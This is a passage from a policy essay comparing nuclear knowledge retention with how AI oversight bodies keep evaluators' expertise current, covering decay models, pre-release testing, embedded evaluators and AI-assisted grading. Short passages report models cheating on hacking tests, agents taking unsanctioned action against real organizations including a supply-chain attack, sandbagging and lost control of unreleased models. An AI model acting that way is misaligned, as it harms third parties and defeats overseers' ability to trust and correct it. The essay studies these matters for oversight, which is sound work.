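On this view, the nuclear precedents have little to offer AI oversight bodies. The argument has three premises:

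1. Nuclear institutions look after a mostly fixed body of knowledge.
2. AI oversight bodies have to keep renewing theirs.
3. Methods that preserve knowledge do not renew it.

If this argument is right, an AI institute that copies the IAEA's retention plans will preserve knowledge that nobody needs any more. Each premise is partly true, but the argument underestimates how much nuclear knowledge changes and overestimates how much AI knowledge does.

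### Static and moving fields

Expertise stays valid for decades in a static field, but people in a changing field have to renew theirs within months or a few years. Most institutions need both kinds of expertise.

Almost all of the NRC's licensing experience is with reactors cooled by ordinary water, but developers of advanced reactors want to use molten salt, liquid sodium or helium gas. A reviewer who has spent twenty years on how hot water corrodes steel pipes has to learn how molten salt corrodes them and how to plan for a sodium fire. She can still use her knowledge of reactor physics and her ability to spot what a company's safety analysis has left out. Developers spend years preparing a design, which gives her time to learn the rest.

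Some of the knowledge needed for "new" reactors is decades old. Oak Ridge ran an experimental molten-salt reactor in the 1960s, and the Navy had already tried liquid-metal cooling in the submarine *Seawolf*. The country has difficulty with these reactors partly because expertise it once had fell out of use. The weapons laboratories have also had to learn new skills, including how to use supercomputers and new manufacturing methods in place of nuclear tests.

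An AI evaluator's knowledge is just as mixed. The durations in this table are rough judgments.

| How long it lasts | Nuclear reviewer | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Decades | Reactor physics, how metals weaken, a plant's design basis | Statistics, experimental design, principles of computer security |
| Several years | Regulations, calculation software, digital controls | Programming tools, how developers build agents |
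| Months | Open license applications, current faults at a plant | Which tests have become too easy, which tricks get past a model's safeguards |

Both jobs have entries in every row, but the evaluator relies on the bottom row much more. An evaluator who knows which tricks worked in the spring may find by the fall that developers have blocked them all, but she will still know how to tell whether a new trick works reliably or only worked twice by chance.

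There is a little evidence that skill in designing tests remains valuable because AI models still lack it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff do this work for a living, so they may have judged the designs strictly. The result also covers only the models available in late 2026, and later ones could do better.

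Archives and filmed interviews preserve knowledge but do not renew it, while schools and practical exercises can also renew it to some extent. The Navy's reactor school could change its course for every class, and a blind problem built around current technology would show which older skills no longer work.

### A model of yearly loss

A simple model shows how departure, disuse and obsolescence combine:

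share of expertise kept each year = (1 − departure) × (1 − disuse) × (1 − obsolescence)

Suppose a nuclear regulator loses 6 percent of its experts in a year, and those who stay lose 2 percent of their expertise to lack of practice and 2 percent to changes in technology. The regulator keeps about 90 percent of its expertise (0.94 × 0.98 × 0.98). Now suppose an AI oversight body loses 15 percent of its experts in a year, and 40 percent of what the rest know goes out of date, but they practice every week and forget nothing. That body keeps 51 percent of its expertise (0.85 × 1 × 0.60).

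| | Nuclear regulator | AI oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| Kept after one year | 90% | 51% |
| Kept after five years | 60% | 3% |
| Half-life | Nearly seven years | About one year |

The half-life is the time it takes to lose half of today's expertise if none is added. Both cases are illustrations. The 6 percent rate is close to the NRC's usual attrition, but the other rates are guesses.

Each institution has to make up its losses through training. If each has 100 experts, the regulator loses the equivalent of about ten a year, because six leave and the 94 who stay lose skills worth about four more. The AI body loses the equivalent of 49 a year, because 15 leave and those who stay lose skills worth another 34.

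How much training this takes depends on how long the subject takes to learn. If a nuclear specialist needs five years and an AI evaluator needs one, both institutions have to provide about 49 person-years of training every year, much of it on the job. The shorter half-life therefore changes who needs training, but not necessarily how much training the institution has to provide. The regulator spends 30 of its 49 person-years on recruits, while the AI body spends 34 on existing staff, or almost five months a year for each of them.

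In the model, if nobody ever left, the half-life of expertise would rise from nearly seven years to about 17 at the regulator, but only from about 12 months to 16 months at the AI body. Even if retention bonuses kept all its staff, the AI body would still have to replace two-fifths of its knowledge every year.

The model assumes that the three losses are independent, which is doubtful. The people who leave an AI institute may be those with the newest skills, because companies want them most. If the 15 percent who leave hold 30 percent of the useful knowledge, the institute keeps 42 percent of its expertise instead of 51 percent.

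The simple model also assumes that all knowledge ages at the same rate. Suppose that half of what evaluators know, such as statistics, never goes out of date, and the other half loses 80 percent of its value in a year. Their knowledge still loses 40 percent of its value in the first year, but much less after that. With the same departures, the institute keeps 31 percent of its original expertise after three years, compared with 13 percent under a constant rate. An AI institute that hires people with strong general skills should therefore lose expertise more slowly than the simple model predicts.

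### How fast organizations forget

Economists have tried to measure forgetting from production records. Workers usually need less time for each ship or aircraft as they gain experience. If they need more time again after production slows down, the factory may have forgotten something. The usual formula is:

experience now = λ × experience last month + what the workers have produced since

The parameter λ (lambda) is the share of experience that is still useful a month later. Researchers estimate it by finding the value that best fits the actual production times. A value of 1 means nothing has been forgotten.

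The best-known case comes from the American shipyards that built large numbers of Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month, according to the newsletter article *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would keep 3 to 14 percent of its knowledge after a year. The article also gives a later estimate by Peter Thompson of 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave 48 to 69 percent after a year.

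Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, goes further and concludes that the rate of forgetting may well be zero. Thompson used records from the National Archives to account for changes in the kinds of ship each yard built. A yard that switches to a more complicated ship takes longer to build it, and an economist who doesn't know about the switch will count the extra time as forgetting. The three estimates for the same ships range from almost total loss within a year to none at all.

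Researchers also disagree about how much aircraft manufacturers forget. Lanier Benkard estimated forgetting from the number of aircraft a manufacturer had built. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) used data from inside manufacturers and argue that other studies overstated forgetting because they lacked information about what else was happening in the factory. They studied the MD-80 and Lockheed L-1011 airliners before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly and then quickly returned to normal, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem?*. Supervisors and managers had worked on the production line during the strikes, so the companies kept their knowledge while the usual workers got out of practice.

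This is reassuring for an institution that keeps its senior people through a short gap, but it is much weaker evidence about a long gap like the one in Fogbank production.

None of these estimates separates the knowledge lost when people leave from the skill lost by people who stay. David and Brachet (2011) could separate the two in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* because their records showed who did each job. They studied about 613,000 ambulance calls for injuries in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest crew, so managers could not assign the hard cases to the best paramedics.

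About a quarter of the experience an ambulance company had at the start of a year was still useful at the end. When someone with no experience replaced an average paramedic, turnover accounted for about 62 percent of the forgetting, and the fading of paramedics' own skills accounted for 38 percent.

These rates are much higher than the 2 percent that the nuclear illustration allows for disuse, but they measure lost experience, and performance falls much less. David and Brachet estimate that 50 percent more experience shortens a call by only about 40 seconds. On their figures for individual paramedics, someone who lost three-quarters of their experience would take about 5 percent longer, or roughly two minutes. That delay could matter a great deal to a badly injured patient, but the paramedic could still do the job.

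The exact rates won't transfer to a regulator or a weapons laboratory. A paramedic handled about 18 injury calls in three months and could see at once how long each had taken, while a reviewer might assess one new reactor design in five years and never find out whether the assessment was right. Speed is also easier to measure than judgment, but a slower reviewer is much less worrying than one who misses a flaw. David and Brachet cite earlier research that found speed fades faster than accuracy.

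Their theory is more useful here than their numbers. They point out that when technology changes, experience with the old technology loses value, so an organization loses less when an experienced person leaves. A regulator that loses its only earthquake specialist may need years to recover, while an AI institute that loses an expert in a two-year-old type of model may be barely affected if someone else understands the new type.

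Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, studied information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies between fiscal 2015 and 2021. Turnover did less harm to agencies that had standardized their tasks and given their chief information officers more central authority. This supports the IAEA's advice to write procedures, at least for projects that resemble earlier ones. In a changing field, however, a standard procedure can also keep people running a test long after it has stopped being informative.

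### How fast technical skills lose value

Job advertisements are a better source on obsolescence because they list the skills employers currently want. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared nearly 23 million American advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it had appeared or become at least 20 times more common by 2019, and old if it had disappeared or become at least five times less common. They counted only skills that appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in either year.

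In 2019, 47 percent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 percent in education and law. In 2007, about 16 percent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash.

Deming and Noray also scored each occupation on how much its skills had changed. They calculated how much the share of advertisements mentioning each skill changed between the two years, then added up the changes for all skills, treating falls as positive numbers. For example, if mentions of Flash fall from 30 percent of advertisements to zero, mentions of Python rise from 10 to 50 percent, and mentions of teamwork stay at 40 percent, the occupation scores 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. Real advertisements mention thousands of skills, so the real scores are higher.

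| Occupation | Skill change, 2007–2019 |
|---|---|
| Computer occupations | 4.80 |
| Engineers | 3.77 |
| Mathematical occupations | 3.51 |
| Physical scientists | 3.42 |
| Average of all occupations | 3.01 |
| School teachers | 1.64 |

Computer jobs changed the most, but engineering jobs also changed faster than average. The gap between them is about 27 percent. The two illustrations above assume a much bigger gap, with expertise going out of date 20 times faster at the AI body than at the nuclear regulator.

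If 16 percent of the computer and mathematical advertisements listed something that became obsolete within 12 years, the equivalent yearly rate is about 1.4 percent. This only approximates the rate at which a person's knowledge ages, because an advertisement lists several skills and most of them did not become obsolete. But it suggests that 40 percent a year is far too high for ordinary computing work. The 40 percent rate could be right for testing the most advanced AI models, but these data provide no evidence for that assumption.

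The data may also miss some of the change. Employers in both years could have asked for "machine learning" and meant very different things. The advertisements stop in 2019, before AI chatbots existed in anything like their present form. In licensed professions, schools may teach new skills without employers having to ask for them, which could make regulated work look more static than it is.

Experienced workers also had to keep learning. In computing and engineering, about 41 percent of job advertisements asked for a new skill, whether they required no experience or more than 12 years. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 percent for beginners' jobs to 24 percent for jobs that required at least four years' experience.

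Deming and Noray describe the value of experience as a race between learning and obsolescence. Suppose an employee learns one unit of useful knowledge a year, and 2 percent of what they already know goes out of date each year. Someone with 20 years' experience then has about 3.5 times as much useful knowledge as someone with five. If 40 percent goes out of date each year, the veteran has only 8 percent more. A regulator in a static field therefore has good reason to pay for seniority, but an AI institute gains little from doing so unless the veteran has lasting skills or learns unusually fast.

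Pay follows this pattern. In an earlier paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), Deming and Noray found that graduates in subjects such as engineering and computer science start out earning more than other graduates, but that this advantage falls by more than half in the first decade of work. The gap may also narrow because graduates in other fields become more valuable as they gain experience, so the decline is a sign of obsolescence but does not show how much of it has occurred.

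They also found that young people with higher scores on an aptitude test were more likely to work in technical jobs at 24, but no more likely to do so at 40. They explain this with a model in which people who learn quickly gain more from a career where their learning accumulates. If this applies to AI testing, an institute could lose its most able evaluators to management or other fields even if it matched the pay of AI companies.

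### Five doublings in eighteen months

The models have changed much faster than the job advertisements. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.4 months) for 2019 to 2025, so progress has sped up considerably.

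Suppose an AI oversight body takes 18 months to hire, clear and train an evaluator. At the current rate, the horizon doubles five times in that time, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when the agency advertised the job, the best model will handle 32-hour tasks when the evaluator finishes training. At the old rate, the increase would have been about sevenfold.

The trend holds up fairly well when researchers change the details of the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task and for people who tried and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Over 18 months, though, a 10 percent change in either direction would put the increase anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic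 error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The time horizon measures what the models can do, so its growth does not mean that the evaluator's knowledge is worth a thirty-second of what it was. An evaluator who could design a fair experiment with a weak model can still design one with a strong model. Her skill loses value only if the change breaks something she relies on, which tends to happen suddenly rather than at a steady rate.

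The tests are the most obvious thing to stop being useful. The tasks behind METR's original estimate mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Such tasks can distinguish a model with a one-hour horizon from one with a four-hour horizon. Once models complete nearly all of them, a better model scores barely higher than a worse one, and METR has to build longer tasks.

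Longer tasks cost more to build because testers have to pay people to do them for comparison. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost a million dollars. If tasks had to get 32 times longer over the next 18 months, the same exercise would take about 102,000 hours and cost at least $32 million, more than three times the American AI center's yearly budget. Testers will presumably find a cheaper method before then, such as estimating how long the tasks take people instead of measuring it, but the results would be less reliable.

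Knowledge of what the best models can do also goes out of date quickly, though it is hard to say how quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this forecast was much too low, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model. That estimate was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because METR's tests were almost too easy for the model.

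In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets may not be comparable, but Cotra's January forecast now looks closer to correct than she thought in March. Cotra is a specialist, yet she changed her mind within seven weeks, and nobody can be sure yet that she was right to. An evaluator therefore needs recent measurements and enough statistics to know when to distrust them, though the statistics learned as a student are sufficient for this.

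### If frontier development stopped

If governments agreed to stop developing more capable AI models and kept to the agreement for 20 years, expertise would almost never go out of date, because last year's strongest model would still be the strongest. The nuclear methods for preserving knowledge would then suit AI oversight bodies much better than they do now. But those bodies would also face the weapons laboratories' problem of skills fading from disuse.

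If the AI body in the earlier illustration still lost 15 percent of its experts each year, and the rest lost 10 percent of their expertise through lack of practice, it would keep 0.85 × 0.90 × 1 ≈ 0.77 of its expertise a year. The half-life would be about two and a half years instead of one. Expertise would last longer than it does now but be harder to replace, since recruits could no longer learn on new frontier models.

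Evaluators would have one advantage over weapons designers, in that they could keep testing the existing models every day. The skills most at risk would be training very large models and predicting how larger ones will behave. Inspectors would need those skills to recognize a secret training run, and governments would need them to decide whether it was safe to resume training such models. AI researchers who had spent 20 years with the same models could easily come to believe they understood larger ones too, much as weapons designers grew overconfident during the 1958 moratorium.

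Some supporters of a halt might be glad to see the skills disappear, as some supporters of disarmament are. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons probably applies less well to AI. AI researchers have published much of what they know as papers and code, which anyone can copy. If chips kept improving, a later team could also make up for some of its missing skill with more computing power. An agreement that also restricted chips would make this harder.

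The best-known call for a pause in AI development was much more modest. An open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Developers were to use the time to agree on safety protocols and make existing systems safer and more reliable. That work would have kept many of their researchers in practice, and people lose little expertise in six months.

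In a 20-year halt, governments would have to decide who should keep the ability to train a frontier model, knowing that those people would also be the best equipped to break the agreement. They could let a few cleared teams train small models under supervision and require them to write down their predictions first, much as weapons scientists do with subcritical experiments. The teams would learn how well they could predict a model somewhat larger than the last one, but not whether the same methods worked above the agreement's limit.

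## How AI oversight bodies could keep up

As long as companies keep releasing more capable models, an AI oversight body has to replace a large part of its knowledge every year. It can retrain its staff or bring in people who already know the newest systems. Either way, it needs help from the companies it oversees, because they own the systems and employ most of the people who understand them. The main methods differ in how quickly they renew expertise and how much they reduce the body's independence.

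### Practice on unreleased models

Oversight bodies can keep up most directly by testing each important model before its release, which keeps evaluators in practice and shows them what has changed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) now does this work regularly, as its blog shows. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026, AISI published tests of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

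Staff who test AI models all year learn things that a course would teach too late. For example, evaluators usually limit how much computing power an AI agent can use on a task. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model looks, and even how fast the field seems to be advancing. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. An evaluator who had stopped testing two years earlier could easily keep the old limit and count the cheating as success.

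Early testing still misses problems. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that testing tends to lag behind.

Tests can also do harm. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other programs depend on. It has since tightened its security and says there is more to do. A public body that practices on dangerous models needs engineers who can contain them, so a very small body would struggle to do this safely.

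In the United States, early access depends on the companies' goodwill. MeriTalk reports that two members of Congress have introduced a bill to let the center ask participating developers for more information about AI systems that carry out AI research. An institute that lost early access could still pay to use the public versions, and it could study open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two leading open models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Staff could still train on models that far behind, but the institute could not rely on them to warn a government about a model due out next week.

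The American government has also divided the work. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. In a letter later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISSI continue its own work alongside these agencies and publish what it could. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House. The agencies developing the classified tests can use secrets that CAISSI can't. But if they take over the hardest tests, CAISSI's evaluators could lose their skills through disuse even if they stay in their jobs.

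### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished AI model may come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, points out that companies often use a model internally long before they release it. The danger also depends on how well they monitor the model, which outsiders can't see. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to do embedded work itself, so it has a stake in the argument, but its point about timing is sound.

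Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they assess how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Working inside the company would also train the evaluators, who would see new methods in use before they were known outside it.

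The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in this position. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan on 19 November, and Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, even internally. CAISSI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and only people who understand training could enforce that rule. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, long enough for METR's time horizon to double five times at its current rate.

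The obvious precedent for AI oversight bodies is the NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at the power plants they inspect. NRC regulations require the plant's owner to give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived. The commission normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

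A seven-year posting suits a nuclear plant that changes slowly, since an inspector needs time to learn its history. An evaluator at an AI company would learn the systems faster and could become attached to the staff just as quickly, so two years seems more sensible. An oversight body could post two evaluators to each company and replace one every year, so that each newcomer works with someone who has been there for a year. With five companies, it would need ten evaluators, and five would return to headquarters each year with fresh knowledge. They should spend some time there before going to a competitor, because they would know trade secrets.

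So far the companies have chosen their own embedded evaluators. In September 2026, leaders of several companies promised to give outsiders employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The agreements are less than three weeks old, so there is little evidence yet of what such evaluators find.

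Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on what they find. These conditions don't address the possibility that evaluators hope to work for the company later. A government could ban its evaluators from joining the company for a year after a posting, though this would deter some good candidates who plan to return to industry.

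### Fixed terms and shared test software

A body can also renew its knowledge through planned turnover, with most staff serving fixed terms or secondments of a few years, much like the IAEA's professionals. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes included "expert talent transfers", which would let each learn from the other without recruiting from a company.

Planned turnover requires fast, steady hiring. Wallich told GovInsider that the British institute had piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up recruitment while keeping the usual interview standards. He also thinks some well-meant civil service rules, such as hiding applicants' names, can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills.

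When the people who wrote the tests leave, others still need to know how they work, and the British institute puts much of this knowledge into software. AISI released Inspect, a framework for testing language models, in 2024. It has since added a library of ready-made tests, tools for reading the records of what agents did, and an Engineering Playbook with parts of its research software. Because anyone can use Inspect, a recruit may already know it and need less training. Outside users can also find mistakes in it.

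Software preserves the steps of a test better than the reasons for them. Suppose an evaluator limits agents to an hour of computing because current models gain nothing from more. After the evaluator leaves, a successor sees only the limit and may keep it too long. Each test should come with a note explaining its settings and what would make it invalid, much like the "Why?" documents at Naval Reactors. The test should also have an expiry date, after which someone has to defend it or retire it.

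### A 100-person body that loses a quarter of its staff each year

Suppose an AI oversight body about the size of Britain's has to choose between long careers and planned turnover. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The body has 100 posts, all filled at the start. If it changes nothing, 25 people leave each year.
- Under the long-career plan, every post is permanent, and better pay and promotion cut departures to 10 a year. The table also shows the result if they fail to.
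- Under planned turnover, 20 posts are permanent and lose 10 percent of their holders a year. The other 80 have fixed terms averaging three and a half years, so about 23 terms end each year, and nobody leaves early.
- People leave at the end of the year, and all permanent staff are equally likely to go.
- An unexpected departure leaves a post empty for 148 days, the NRC's average in fiscal 2023. The body fills fixed-term posts immediately because it can advertise early.
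- Every recruit arrives knowing the current models. Another 30 staff spend three months of each year retraining on them. Both groups count as up to date until the year ends.

| | Long careers, if better pay works | Long careers, if it fails | Planned turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires over four years | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Original staff left after four years | 66 | 32 | 13 |
| Posts empty, on average | 4 | 10 | 1 |
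| Share trained on current models | 40% | 55% | 55% |

Planned turnover looks slightly better than successful long careers at keeping knowledge current. The long-career body could reach 55 percent by retraining 15 more people a year, which would take 45 months of work. Planned turnover requires 15 more recruits a year, and if each works at half speed for the first six months, the body also loses 45 months of work. So if better pay does keep people, long careers are the better plan, because the body would have five times as many of its original staff and lose about the same amount of work.

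Few AI bodies can offer pay that good, however, and most would probably end up in the middle column. They would keep more of their original staff than under planned turnover, but could not choose who stayed. Suppose five people maintain the test software. If each has a 25 percent chance of leaving every year, there is a 15 percent chance that all five are gone after four years. If they hold permanent posts with 10 percent annual attrition, the chance is about 0.5 percent. A body that can't keep everyone should reserve its best pay for people whose knowledge stays useful for years, such as software maintainers and statisticians, and plan for the rest to leave.

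The result depends heavily on where recruits come from. If only half of them know the current models, the share of staff who are up to date falls to about 43 percent under planned turnover and 35 percent under successful long careers. A body that recruits mainly from universities without access to the best models would gain less from turnover.

### A national AI laboratory

The United States could move the technical work to a contractor that can pay staff more. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research and development center, the same kind of institution as Los Alamos. The Commerce Department would fund it and set its goals, and an outside organization would run it and hire the staff. The laboratory would test models, develop standards and study how to make AI systems more secure.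 It could experiment on existing models, which costs far less than training new ones as large as the industry's.

The proposal estimates that a prototype with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it cites the example of the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That budget comes to about $186,000 per employee for all expenses, less than the top salary on the ordinary federal scale. Yet the proposal also says that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal cap. At $400,000 per person, $130 million would pay for 325 people and leave nothing for computers, so freedom from the federal pay scale is useful only if Congress also provides the money.

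Researchers might accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. According to the proposal, many top industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower salaries. The time needed to set up and staff a center is a bigger difficulty than pay. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, so one announced in January 2027 would open around July 2028 and would then have to fill its posts.

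The laboratory would also need a competent sponsor. Federal rules require Commerce to show that it has enough expertise to judge the center's work. Under the proposal, CAISSI would judge that work and exchange staff with the laboratory. CAISSI could then lose its best evaluators to the laboratory's higher pay, the same risk that NNSA runs with its contractors. If CAISSI stayed as small as it is now, the government could end up as dependent on its contractor as NASA was before the *Columbia* accident. The proposal mentions other problems with such centers, including micromanagement by the sponsor and a tendency to drift into new work.

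Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would put AI evaluation in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already have classified computers and long experience handling secrets. That might save some set-up time, but the bill would not by itself give the laboratories people who know frontier models.

### Hiring outside evaluators

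Using existing evaluators is quicker. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys a growing number of state, federal and industry plans to use them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, two of the three main bills in Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent verifiers instead of government testers.

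In September 2026, California passed laws to set standards for verification organizations and create a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent tests for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill has no such provision. The two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

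Outside groups can pay more than a government and hire faster, and several already have the necessary skills, but they may depend on the companies they judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies now either test their own models or choose who does. It proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. A draft bill from Anthropic would let companies pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule is too weak, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. A clearinghouse that assigned the evaluators would remove much of that incentive.

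Personal ties are harder to remove. METR says that it takes no money from frontier companies. But Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small. They are right, and a government that excluded everyone with a connection would have few competent evaluators left. Instead, the government should require evaluators to disclose their connections, and it should send important cases to two unrelated groups.

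A government that hires outsiders still has to judge their work. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and someone there would have to understand the warning. The department would also need to know which evaluators are competent. In an auditing game, one team hides a problem in a model and another tries to find it. AISI has used one to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. A regulator could require evaluators to pass an auditing game before joining its registry, with a new hidden problem each time.

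### Using AI to test AI

Evaluators already hand some of their work to AI systems. NIST says CAISSI runs both automated and human-assisted tests of hacking ability. Inspect, software from Britain's AISI, can use one model to grade another's answers. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models, a task its red team would otherwise do by hand. AISI also offers Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record.

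These descriptions don't show how much time the tools save, but a simple calculation suggests that the gain could be large. If a test produces 10,000 records of what agents did, and a person needs six minutes to read each one, reading them all takes 1,000 hours. If an AI system picks out 500 suspicious records, people can read those in 50 hours.

Staff have to use some of the time saved to check the system. Suppose 100 of the records contain a serious problem and the AI finds 80 of them. The other 20 are among the 9,500 records that nobody has read. If staff read 500 of those at random, they have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the missed problems and concluding that the system works perfectly. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 1,300, which would take another 130 hours. The whole job would then take 180 hours, which is still more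 than five times faster than reading everything.

The check works only if staff can recognize a problem when they read about one. People who spend years approving an AI system's verdicts will get worse at judging for themselves, just as weapons designers lost skills they no longer used. An institute could have each evaluator grade some records every week before seeing the AI's grades, and track how often the two differ. In 2025 AISI published a statistical method for assessing AI graders, but comparing their grades with human grades is useful only as long as the humans grade well.

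Using a company's model to judge that company is also risky. The model might share the blind spots of the model it grades or favor its answers, and the company could change or withdraw it without notice. An oversight body could use a competitor's model, but the competitor has its own interest in the result. An open-weight model running on the body's own computers is safer, even if it is several months behind the leading models. For important findings, it would be worth running two graders from different developers and having a person read every case where their grades differ.

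AI tools can speed up routine work, but METR's experience suggests that people still have to decide what to test. If an oversight body cut staff because of the hours saved, it would lose the people who make those decisions. Using the hours for retraining instead could keep more of them up to date.

### The case for relying on companies and the courts

All these methods assume that a public body should try to keep up. Some people think it can't, and that trying wastes money. A White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise and can slow down their own models if they think the danger is serious. In September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", though ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

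Others would add legal duties that need fewer government experts. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) is a draft law that would make frontier developers more transparent and hold them accountable through the common law, under which injured people can sue. It would also set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. California already has a disclosure law for frontier developers, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries it out will matter around the world. A draft federal bill from June 2026 combined disclosure with a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

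This view has strengths. A company's engineers know its model better than any outside tester will, and a body with CAISSI's budget could never repeat all their tests. A court doesn't have to keep up with AI between cases, since each side can hire experts when needed. The risk of a huge damages award also gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Public testing can go wrong too, as the British institute's incident showed.

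But disclosure is only useful if someone can tell whether a report is complete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the main requirements of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including comparable reports and outside audits, rely on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Somebody independent has to develop those methods, and that takes the same scarce skills as testing. A letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) says that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

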